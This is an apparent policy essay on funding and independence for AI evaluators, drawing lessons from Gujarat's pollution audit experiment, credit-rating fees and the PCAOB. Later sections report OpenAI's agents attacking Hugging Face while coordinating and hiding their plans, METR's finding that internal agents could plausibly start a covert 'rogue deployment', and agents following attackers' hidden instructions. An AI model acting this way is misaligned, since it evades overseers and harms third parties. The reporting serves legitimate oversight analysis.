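In 1995, farmers in Gujarat, India, sued their government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court ordered the most polluting factories to have an outside firm audit them every year, in addition to inspections by the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the board had too few staff to inspect every factory. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor.

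Under rules that were strict on paper, an auditor had to visit three times a year, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for filing a false report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Doing the work properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had never taken.

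Together with the board, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed this kind of audit. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a price agreed with the plant.
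- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the repeats.

For the last of these, the researchers scored each pollutant as follows:

difference = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / (standard deviation of the repeat readings)

Dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much readings normally vary, puts different pollutants on the same scale. The researchers averaged the differences separately for six water pollutants and three air pollutants, then took the midpoint of the two averages. An auditor that matched the repeats exactly scored zero. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500. The average was still 45,000, so the bonuses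 did not raise the total bill.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Among the plants that kept the old system, auditors reported that 93% met the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, and that 73% were at between 75% and 100% of the limit. Repeat measurements found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

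Under the new system, the rate of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some cheating continued. Auditors still reported 39% of the plants as just below the particulate limit, while repeat tests found 14% in that range.

Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, worked under the old and new rules at the same time. These firms reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The incentives must have changed how existing auditors behaved, because better auditors replacing worse ones can't explain a difference within the same firms.

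About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. The clearest fall was in water pollution, and it came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose.

Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the board's penalties. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in under 10% of cases where the plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit. Plants seem to have reduced their pollution where an honest report could have led to their closure.

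The researchers estimate that the new system costs about $1,300 per plant and that the cleaner air and water are worth about $7,300. They call these figures far from definitive because the value of the avoided harm depends on several strong assumptions.

### Why the four changes can't be separated

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so comparing them with the other plants can't show how much each part contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test each part separately. They also expected some parts to fail on their own. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, auditors paid a fixed fee from a central pool would still compete for work by being lenient.

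Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little. The new fee was 21,000 rupees above the average old price, but taking real measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing them, so on average an auditor could still make more money by cheating. The repeat measurements made cheating risky, because an auditor caught lying might lose future work.

When the bonuses began at the start of the year, reported pollution at the plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. This suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own, although something else could have changed at the same time. There is weaker evidence that auditors whose work the colleges had recently rechecked became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they thought they could be caught there too.

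The central pool held money that the researchers had raised for the study, so the plants in the new system did not pay for their audits. The experiment therefore stopped plants from choosing their auditors and from paying them at the same time. It is excellent evidence against letting a firm hire its own auditor, but it can't show that industry money is harmless once the firm can't choose its auditor.

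Gujarat made part of the reform permanent. In January 2015, after the High Court had approved the change, the board began to assign auditors at random for a set fee. But according to 3ie, in 2019 the board still had no programme of repeat measurements at the plants, and its officials only read through the audit reports. A former official said the board had taken up only the suggestions that were "practicable". A plant can still bribe an auditor it didn't choose, and if Duflo and colleagues are right about how the parts of the reform fit together, the board left out the part that made cheating risky.

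### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, moved in the opposite direction. They used to sell their ratings to investors, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses the four-year gap between when Moody's and S&P began charging issuers. It compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings as well.

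The average rise in S&P's ratings was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. The rise lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) looked at the same change and found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and quicker at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. If so, S&P may have been too harsh before 1974. Both studies found that ratings rose, but they differ on whether this made them less reliable. The first has more direct evidence of a conflict of interest, because the rise was limited to the bonds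 where S&P had most reason to please the issuer. But the second measures how well ratings predict defaults, which is their purpose.

Ratings that investors pay for can be biased too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research finding that investors' financial positions influenced the ratings they paid for. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably spot a doubtful rating. A government that pays for AI tests also has preferences about the results, for instance if it wants domestic models to look better than foreign ones.

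The switch at S&P, like the experiment in Gujarat, changed two things at once. Issuers began to pay, and they gained bargaining power because they could withhold their business. The size of the fee seems to have mattered, but a large fee gives payers more power mainly when they can take it elsewhere. The table shows the possible combinations.

| | The firm chooses its tester | Somebody else chooses |
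|---|---|---|
| **The firm pays** | Gujarat's old audits; S&P after 1974; private auditors hired by AI developers | Inspections by the US accounting board; most of the pooled funds proposed for AI |
| **Somebody else pays** | Outside researchers whom an AI developer invites but doesn't pay | The Gujarat experiment; S&P before 1974; AISI and CAISI |

Both studies compare the top-left cell of the table with the bottom-right cell. A levy on AI developers would belong in the top-right cell, where there are working institutions but no study as good as these two.

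### The accounting board

The best-known of these institutions is the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, to oversee the firms that audit publicly traded companies. It is a private non-profit corporation, but it decides which firms may audit those companies, inspects the firms' work, and can investigate and fine them.

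*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects US audit firms, is funded. Its main income is a compulsory "accounting support fee" on listed companies and on brokers and dealers. A company that doesn't pay faces legal action. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, approves the board's budget. Neither an audit firm nor the company whose accounts it audited can choose the inspector.

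This arrangement separates the payer from the inspector more thoroughly than drug review fees do. A drug company pays the agency that judges its product, and the industry negotiates the agency's deadlines. A listed company pays for inspections of its auditor, and the amount is based on a budget the SEC has approved. The company still owes the fee if an inspection embarrasses it, though it can complain to the SEC or to Congress.

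Listed companies still hire and pay their own auditors. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former SEC chairmen told Congress it should make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The American system therefore rechecks auditors' work, as in Gujarat, but lacks Gujarat's random assignment of auditors. Duflo and colleagues think rechecks alone give weak incentives, because an auditor with a reputation for leniency will still attract clients. The board's power to fine auditors and ban them from the market should make up for some of this weakness.

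The board is good evidence that a government can make an industry pay for inspections without letting it choose the inspectors. By itself, though, it doesn't show how much this improves the inspections.

A British arrangement could help answer that question. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, can require a firm to undergo a review by an independent expert, known as a "skilled person". Kalkar and colleagues note that sometimes the FCA appoints the expert and sometimes the firm does, but the firm pays either way. Comparing the two sets of reviews would come close to isolating the effect of who chooses the expert. The FCA may appoint the expert itself in the more serious cases, though, so a researcher would have to compare firms with similar problems.

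### Who would run a fund for AI testing

Several groups want to apply this model to AI through a pooled fund, which would collect money from many developers and pay testers. The proposals mostly concern independent verification organisations (IVOs), such as those the FRONTIER Act would license. Kalkar and colleagues give the most detailed plan. Several of them have a stake in the proposal because they work for organisations that evaluate AI and might receive money from such a fund, but they also propose tight limits on what evaluators could earn and how.

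In their plan, one body would license the IVOs and check the quality of their work. A fund administrator, housed inside that body but governed separately, would collect a compulsory fee from developers and choose and pay an IVO for each evaluation. Developers and IVOs would have no part in governing the administrator. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, as the SEC does for the accounting board, and outside auditors would check its accounts every year.

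The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

| Account | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| Core verification | The planned evaluations |
| Protected reserve | Repeating evaluations, responding to incidents and retesting |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Training, proficiency tests for evaluators and methods that anyone can use |
| Public reporting | Publishing combined findings from many evaluations |
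| Administration and oversight | Assigning work, security, financial audits and appeals |

The protected reserve is probably the most valuable of the five. Written rules would specify when the administrator must release the money, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto a recheck. Gujarat's regulator had to fund and staff its rechecks from a tight general budget, and four years after the reform it still hadn't started them. A separate account would make rechecks harder to neglect.

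Independent verification organizations (IVOs) would compete for each job by submitting an evaluation plan. An independent committee would first reject technically weak plans, then compare the prices of the rest. If several IVOs qualified, the committee could rotate the work among them. A developer could object to an IVO because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of expertise, but couldn't ask for a different one in the hope of a more favorable report.

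The administrator would pay in stages as the IVO finished parts of the agreed work. The IVO would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults, which avoids the problem with charging firms only when an inspector finds a breach. The administrator wouldn't see the findings, so it couldn't favour IVOs that pleased developers. It would, however, consider how well an IVO's earlier work had done in quality checks.

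Developers would still have some influence. The fee would depend on how much work a developer is expected to create for the tester, including how many families of models it has and how often it changes them significantly. A developer could save money by describing a large change as a small one. Kalkar and colleagues also cite the American drug-review fee as a model, despite the bargaining that comes with it. A law that only stops developers from choosing their tester would still let them negotiate how long the tester may take.

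#### Joining by choice

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. This neutral assignment resembles what worked in Gujarat. But the developers' fee would be "opt-in", so a company could stay out of the scheme and pay nothing.

This gives up much of the benefit, because a developer that expected a bad report would have the most reason not to join. A large developer could also threaten to leave, as Alder could in the earlier example, without even giving up frontier models. Making participation compulsory doesn't completely solve the problem. The law required audits in Gujarat, yet about three in ten plants filed no report in each year of the experiment, and the researchers suspect that very dirty plants were among them.

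An optional scheme would be easier to start, and customers or insurers might push developers to join. California's SB 813, now law, is optional for developers too.

The federation prefers private auditors under federal oversight partly because, in its view, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of the president. The events at CAISI in 2026 support its concern. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so an administration that could pressure CAISI could presumably pressure the officials who assign the auditors.

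#### Influence over the methods

An independent non-profit would manage the fund that Tech Policy Press describes, partly because competitors that pool their money can face problems under competition law. To qualify for payment, an assessor would need a record of red-team work and good security. The fund would also keep a list of approved testing methods, which industry, academics and non-profits would help write.

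Developers know a lot about how to test their models, so it makes sense to consult them. But a company that can no longer choose its tester may still gain a lot by influencing which tests are used. If the approved list of tests included benchmarks but left out slow tests of AI agents, even an assessor with no ties to the developer would produce a narrow report.

#### An auditor of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) bases its proposals on private auditors with deep access to a company's confidential information. It calls for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor. It also says there is an urgent need to explore payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

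They also recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the accounting board. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would pay for studies of how good the audits are. Like the accounting board, this body could punish careless auditors, but it wouldn't by itself stop developers from hiring their own auditors.

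Brundage and colleagues point out that even an auditor with complete financial independence could be deceived by the company. They define four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest. They consider the top two levels currently impossible for technical and organisational reasons.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI chose a different approach in September 2026, when both promised to "embed" outside evaluators in their companies, with privileges similar to an employee's and access to models before release. Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to carry out such evaluations, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

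Embedded evaluators could learn things that a tester outside the company never would, such as how engineers responded to a worrying result. But the developer still chooses them, as it does any private auditor it hires, so they belong on the left side of the table above, whoever pays them.

Working closely with a company's staff may also affect an evaluator's judgment. Duflo and colleagues cite research arguing that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The results from Gujarat are more encouraging, because the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, while an embedded evaluator might spend months with the people they are judging. Many AI evaluators already share social circles with developers' employees.

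Within weeks, a dispute began over what the reviews would make public. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Reuters report of 13 October on the dispute and warn that it threatens the evaluators' independence. Two days later, Anthropic published an update saying that evaluators would get "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", which Kalkar and colleagues find vague.

Developers have some good reasons to want control over publication. A report could reveal trade secrets, or describe a way round a model's safeguards before the developer has fixed it. But if the developer decides what is published, it can release the reassuring reports and keep the others private. The public would then learn little, even if the evaluator were completely honest.

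Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the developer and to the body that licenses the evaluators. The public would get a statement of each evaluation's scope, overall result and limits. A developer could dispute a finding before a panel of other evaluators, but an unresolved problem would stay on the record. Brundage and colleagues would also let outsiders see only a summary or a redacted version, and would send the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Under either plan, someone outside the company needs the full report to notice a misleading summary, so sending it to regulators only in some cases is a weakness of the Brundage plan.

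Under the first plan, an evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. A developer that withheld information would then get a public finding of insufficient evidence instead of a pass. This would especially help embedded evaluators, because they depend on the company for nearly all their information.

The two approaches could be combined by having a pooled fund choose and pay evaluators who work inside the companies. Developers would give the evaluators access but would not pay their salaries. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have offered this arrangement.

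### What carries over to a government evaluator

A developer can't shop for a government evaluator the way Gujarat's factories shopped for auditors, because CAISI and AISI don't compete for clients, although a company might favour one country's evaluator over the other's. Random assignment, perhaps the most important part of the Gujarat experiment, would therefore make little difference to government testing. For the same reason, the case for letting industry pay is stronger for a public evaluator than for a private auditor, provided payment is compulsory.

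Developers still choose whether to take part, when, and with which version of a model. Gujarat's plants similarly knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, and the unannounced repeats were partly a check on this. An AI evaluator could make a similar check by testing a model after its release, as an ordinary customer, and comparing it with the version the developer had supplied. This would reveal changes to the safeguards without requiring the developer's consent, but it wouldn't show what the model could do with its safeguards removed.

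Rechecks would be affordable. If a second team repeated one in five tests, as in Gujarat, the earlier hypothetical example of 20 tests would need four repeats. These would add about $4 million, or 5%, to yearly costs of $80 million. AISI and CAISI could repeat each other's tests if the developer agreed and the two governments trusted each other with the results.

The repeat tests would work best for benchmarks, where two teams should get nearly the same score. An AI agent may behave differently each time it runs, so two honest teams could get different results. Each team would have to run the test many times to learn how much the results normally vary. The researchers in Gujarat could estimate this variation from the spread of their repeat readings.

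Bonuses for accuracy transfer less well to AI testing. In Gujarat, a second sample from the same chimney gave a reasonably good measure of actual emissions. But two teams testing an AI model can both miss a dangerous capability because neither knows how to elicit it, and a bonus for agreement would then reward them for making the same mistake. The bonus would also encourage them to choose tests with clear scores, as the multitask model predicts.

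Gujarat's old audit prices show the risk of setting a charge too low. Auditors who received 24,000 rupees for a job costing 40,000 did less than the job required. Officials at a public evaluator are unlikely to invent results, but they would have to test less thoroughly if a law capped the charge below the cost of a thorough test and taxpayers didn't make up the difference.

A fund administrator could be useful even if there were only one evaluator. Developers would pay the fund, and the fund would give the evaluator a fixed yearly budget. The evaluator's managers would then have less reason to think about any particular developer's payment. This goes further than keeping testers out of decisions about fees, because the evaluator's income would no longer depend on what it did that year. The fund would need a reserve in case its largest payer left.

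Whoever approved that budget would gain some of the influence the developers lost. If the Commerce Department had the SEC's role, the administration that stopped CAISI from publishing could also cut CAISI's share of the developers' money. A board whose members served fixed terms would be harder to pressure, but only a law could give the evaluator a right to publish.

The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI testing. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator could close them once it had honest reports. CAISI and AISI can't stop a release, so more accurate tests would probably change developers' behaviour less, unless the results became public or another part of government had the power to act on them.

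## Which AI tests a fee would pay for, how often, and what would be published

A pooled fund can separate a developer's payment from the evaluator's budget, but someone still has to decide which work the fund may pay for. Public evaluators do at least six kinds of work, and only some of them have an obvious customer. The predictions here about fees are all inferred from regulators in other industries and from how AI tests work.

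| Work | Who could receive the bill | Funding most likely to sustain it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release test of a developer's model | That developer | Levy plus a small charge per test |
| Retest after release | That developer, if it agrees or a law requires the retest | Levy |
| Investigation of an incident | The developer whose model caused it | Levy with a reserve |
| Test of a foreign or open-weight model | Often nobody | Appropriation |
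| Research on loss of human control | All frontier developers together | Levy or appropriation |
| Building new tests | All frontier developers together | Levy or appropriation |

Pre-release tests are the easiest to charge for, because the developer agrees to the test and gets a report. A per-test charge would probably keep them funded even if the legislature cut the evaluator's budget. But if the evaluator couldn't charge for anything else, its managers would probably move staff towards these tests. Some HSE inspectors felt a similar pressure to fill chargeable days.

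Retests are harder to fund through per-test fees, because a developer could save money by describing a large update as a small one. A levy removes that saving and could also pay for unannounced tests that the evaluator runs as an ordinary customer.

A fee for investigating incidents could discourage developers from reporting them, even if it seems fair to charge a developer whose model caused one. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a member of Congress complained that reporting such incidents is still voluntary. Federal guidance from October 2026 defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the guidance has a separate category for near-misses. If developers were billed only for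 incidents, they would have a reason to call them near-misses. They could also blame an attacker, because an agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions doesn't count as acting uninstructed.

Research on loss of human control often covers several companies at once. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people's knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). An evaluator could bill each company for the time spent on its models, but could not easily bill for the methods it used on all of them. Under the multitask model, a per-test charge would draw staff away from such work.

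### Tests that wear out

New tests also serve all developers, and the evaluator has to keep replacing them. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how well a single question distinguishes between advanced models:

usefulness = *φ*(*θ* − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

Here *θ* is the question's difficulty and *c* is the ability of the best models. The function *φ* is highest when the two are equal, so a question loses value once the best models' ability far exceeds its difficulty. The last term, *z*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the question has become, for example because it appeared in training data. A question with *z* = 0.5 is half as useful as a fresh one of the same difficulty.

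Esposito and Zhang assume that questions get increasingly expensive to write as they get harder, because few experts can write one that is hard for the best models. They also assume that a private company captures only a fraction of a good test's value to society. If that fraction is a quarter, the company stops investing when another $1 million would still bring society about $4 million of benefit. If these assumptions hold, companies will invest too little in tests, which is a reason to fund them through a levy or taxes.

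A per-test charge would also have to rise if tests stopped being useful sooner. Suppose a new test costs $3 million to build and the evaluator uses it on 20 models a year. To recover that cost, the evaluator must charge $50,000 per use if the test lasts three years, or $300,000 if it lasts six months.

NIST is already building some of this. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the agency's AI Technology Evaluation will supply exclusive data for grading models in selected areas.

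### Chinese models and the missing payer

CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models whose developers had no reason to pay for the testing. In May 2026 it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly level with newer American ones. In July, CAISI and AISI published a joint test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

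Both models are open-weight, so an evaluator can download and test them without the developer's permission, even if the developer refuses to pay.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the two parts of the July test. In the first, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in a component of Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. It never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks.

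The second part simulated an attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with such attacks. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Small businesses would benefit from knowing this, but none would have ordered the test.

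A law could instead charge someone other than the developer, such as the cloud companies that host Chinese models for American customers. But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much American use of these models is hard to track. A charge on hosts would also miss companies that run the models on their own computers.

A levy on American developers could pay for tests of their competitors, but it would give the developers a commercial reason to ask for more of those tests and for comparisons that make their own models look good. The Decoder already suspects CAISI of having a political agenda. It cites an independent index that shows a fairly steady gap between American and Chinese models, whereas CAISI found that the gap was widening. The index and CAISI use different tests, so the disagreement doesn't prove bias, but a levy would give readers another reason to doubt CAISI's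 result. An appropriation is probably the better way to fund this work.

Fast testing also costs money. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese model release, according to a Chinese translation on the website Huxiu. To meet that deadline, an evaluator would need to have tests ready and staff available, but a per-test charge wouldn't pay for either between releases. A quick assessment might also give false reassurance, because the House committee warns that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

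Even these tests rely on help from American companies. The institutes ran the American models with some safeguards switched off, presumably with the developers' agreement. A developer disputing its fee could withhold that help, and CAISI would lose its comparison.

### What tests cost

Computing for a routine test can be cheap. The institutes gave Kimi K3 a limit of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If the limit applied to each of the ten attempts, then:

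maximum cost = attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token

At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the network test would cost at most 10 × 100 × $5 = $5,000 in computing.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that computing isn't CAISI's main constraint, and expects classified computer systems and experts who could earn more in industry to cost more. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published the paper in June as an annotated copy of a proposal by OpenAI.

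An investigation can need far more computing. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another non-profit, study the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigation used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run the company's models, according to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

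The computing probably cost more than the people. At IFP's rate of $350,000 a year for each technical employee, three people working full time for two months would cost $175,000, while the computing credits were worth $400,000. Supplying the computing presumably cost OpenAI less than that, but an outside evaluator without credits would have to pay the full price.

At that price, 25 investigations would use up CAISI's whole $10 million appropriation. METR has documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving at the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log every incident and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. A public evaluator doing these investigations would need to limit the number of cases or find much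 more money.

Longer research programmes are more expensive still. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR told potential donors that each of its three main programmes, on capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring, could use about $5 million in 2026. The $15 million total comes from an appeal for donations, so it isn't a neutral estimate, but it suggests that CAISI could not fund similar work from its present appropriation.

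An evaluator that charges for its costs would also have to track how much computing it uses. METR (2026) disclosed that an intruder had used about $600,000 of its free credits over three weeks. METR failed to notice partly because its own tests use so many tokens. A public evaluator with similar records would find it hard to defend an itemised bill.

### What OpenAI's credits did and didn't buy

METR does not accept payment for assessing risks from AI models, but companies give it access and free tokens. These don't seem to have made its report on the Hugging Face attack more lenient. METR and Redwood published 91 pages, compared with 37 in OpenAI's own account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Indian Express reported that the longer document revealed how the agents had coordinated their plans and tried to keep them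 secret.

OpenAI had other ways to control the inquiry. It set the terms and limited the scope to about a week, although the incident had lasted two months. In an opening statement that beSpacific (2026) reproduced, METR says its researchers spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. The scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation, and its plans to fix the problems.

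A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that the researchers had no access to the model behind 95% of the activity. Another pointed out that OpenAI twice let the researchers come back for more information when their first access was not enough.

The researchers also had an AI model read the agents' records, and that model was from the same family as those in the attack. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that this analysis was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. With $400,000 of its own, METR could perhaps have checked the analysis with another company's model, if OpenAI had agreed to share the records with that company. But money alone would not have widened the scope or given METR access to the missing model.

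A fee law could require developers to supply computing and access for tests of their own models, so that testing would not depend on voluntary help they could withdraw. Without such a rule, a levy-funded evaluator might spend much of the money it collected from OpenAI on OpenAI's tokens.

### How many models an evaluator could test

CAISI averaged about two evaluations a month up to May 2026, if it did all of them after its first agreements in August 2024. OpenAI alone released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra within roughly half a year. If each of the five developers with CAISI agreements released a major model every three months, CAISI would have 20 models a year to test, not counting updates and foreign models.

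CAISI's past rate would be just enough to evaluate each of the 20 models once. But an evaluation can mean a single benchmark or weeks of red-teaming, so the count doesn't show whether CAISI could test them all thoroughly.

Releases that come close together can cause delays even when an evaluator has enough staff on average. Suppose it has three teams, and each test takes a team four weeks. It can run 39 tests a year, almost twice as many as it needs for 20 models. But if five developers each submit a model in the same week, two of the models wait four weeks for a team, and their results arrive after eight weeks.

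*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) suggests that developers may agree to testing two or three weeks before release. In the example, even the first three results would come too late. If the work can be split, the evaluator could assign two teams to each model, but it would then need more teams for a busy month.

A levy could pay for those extra teams. Under a per-test charge, a team earns nothing while it waits for a model, so managers would have a reason to hire fewer people and let developers queue. Under either system, the extra money would probably take time to help, because the evaluator has to recruit staff first. Khan notes that special hiring powers can speed up recruitment but don't close the gap with industry pay.

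### When the evaluator misses its deadline

OpenAI's proposal would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

Khan objects that this rule could let a model go on sale untested when CAISI had too much work. Khan suggests matching CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations, or giving it a limited extension when it runs late. The paper accepts that there is a case for not letting a single government office stop a release, but argues that having no way to block one would significantly reduce safety.

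Fees would probably help CAISI meet more deadlines by letting it hire more testers. They would also add pressure to finish if CAISI earned the money only for tests it completed on time. In the earlier example, the evaluator would lose its $4 million charge if a test were late. To avoid that, it might drop a slow test of an AI agent and submit the benchmark scores it already had. With a levy, or a charge due when the developer submits the model, the evaluator would get the money even if the test were late. Deadlines could still rush the work, as they seem to have done in drug reviews.

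Developers would also have less reason to pay for speed than drug companies do, because under OpenAI's plan they could release a model after the deadline whether or not CAISI had finished. A developer expecting a bad report might prefer CAISI to be short of staff, or might answer its questions slowly. The law could extend the deadline by the time CAISI spent waiting for access or information.

OpenAI nevertheless wants a larger CAISI. OpenAI's plan would also replace state laws on the same risks with one national framework, which could help the company more than a delay in testing would hurt it. Khan points out that the plan leaves open who would pay for compliance.

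Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a system in which the government could block or reverse releases that failed testing. Developers would have a stronger reason to pay for quick tests, and their bargain with the government might look more like the one drug companies made over review fees. AI developers would also have more reason to press for lenient tests, because a bad result could stop their sales.

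### What the public gets to read

| Who reports | What the public usually gets | Does it name the model? | Who can leave things out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Selected findings and summaries of trends | Sometimes | AISI, with ministers above it |
| CAISI | Assessments of Chinese models, then very little after mid-2026 | Yes for Chinese models, not always for American ones | The administration |
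| Developers' system cards | The developer's account of its own tests and some outside ones | Yes | The developer |
| METR's Hugging Face inquiry | A long report on about one week | Yes, at least the company | OpenAI could redact it |

Developers publish documents called system cards with new models. These can include faults that outside testers found, such as those AISI reported to OpenAI and Anthropic, but the developer chooses what to disclose.

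The Kimi K3 assessment named the Chinese model but not the top American models it was compared with (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). There may be a good security reason for this, since the American models had some safeguards switched off, although CAISI named both models when it compared DeepSeek with GPT-5 in May. Whatever the reason, the companies that cooperated got more privacy than the one that didn't, even though none had paid a fee. Developers that paid would probably expect at least as much.

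Transformer reported that the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing assessments in June, but NIST published this assessment on 23 July. The halt may have started later than reported, or officials may have made an exception for a Chinese model or for joint work with AISI. An exception for Chinese models would mean the public mainly sees results for companies that could never become paying customers.

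OpenAI's plan would leave publication to developers, which would have to disclose CAISI's findings and how they responded. Khan raises a similar problem with the plan's transparency reports, which developers would write and redact themselves. The permitted reasons for redaction, including security and trade secrets, are broad enough to cover almost anything. The yearly audit would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework, not whether its redactions were justified.

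A fee law could deal with this by making the evaluator publish its own report by a fixed date. The developer could add a reply but could not delay publication, except for a limited time to fix a flaw that attackers could use. The fee would be the same whatever the result, and due before the developer saw the result. Otherwise a company could withhold payment to bargain over an unfavorable finding.

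Khan's suggestions for transparency reports would also suit an evaluator's reports. The law would list what each report must contain, name someone to settle disputes over redactions, and require a confidential unredacted copy for a regulator. METR adds another useful safeguard in its opening statement by confirming that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, which readers can't tell from a redacted report.

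Evaluators have good reason to keep some material secret even if the developer doesn't object. Esposito and Zhang distinguish between publishing a test's questions, which makes them less useful, and publishing the procedures for writing and scoring them, which makes the test easier to trust. A law could require publication of the procedures but exempt the questions.

A strict publication rule could drive away the developers with the worst results if testing remained voluntary. Ball and Frazier doubt that the president has clear legal power to compel testing. Congress would therefore have to require it, or at least let CAISI publish the names of companies that refused.

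### How to detect an effect

An evaluator could show whether a fee had changed its work only if it had records from before the fee began. There may still be time to collect them in the United States. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that it was unclear in early December what the new Congress would do about AI.

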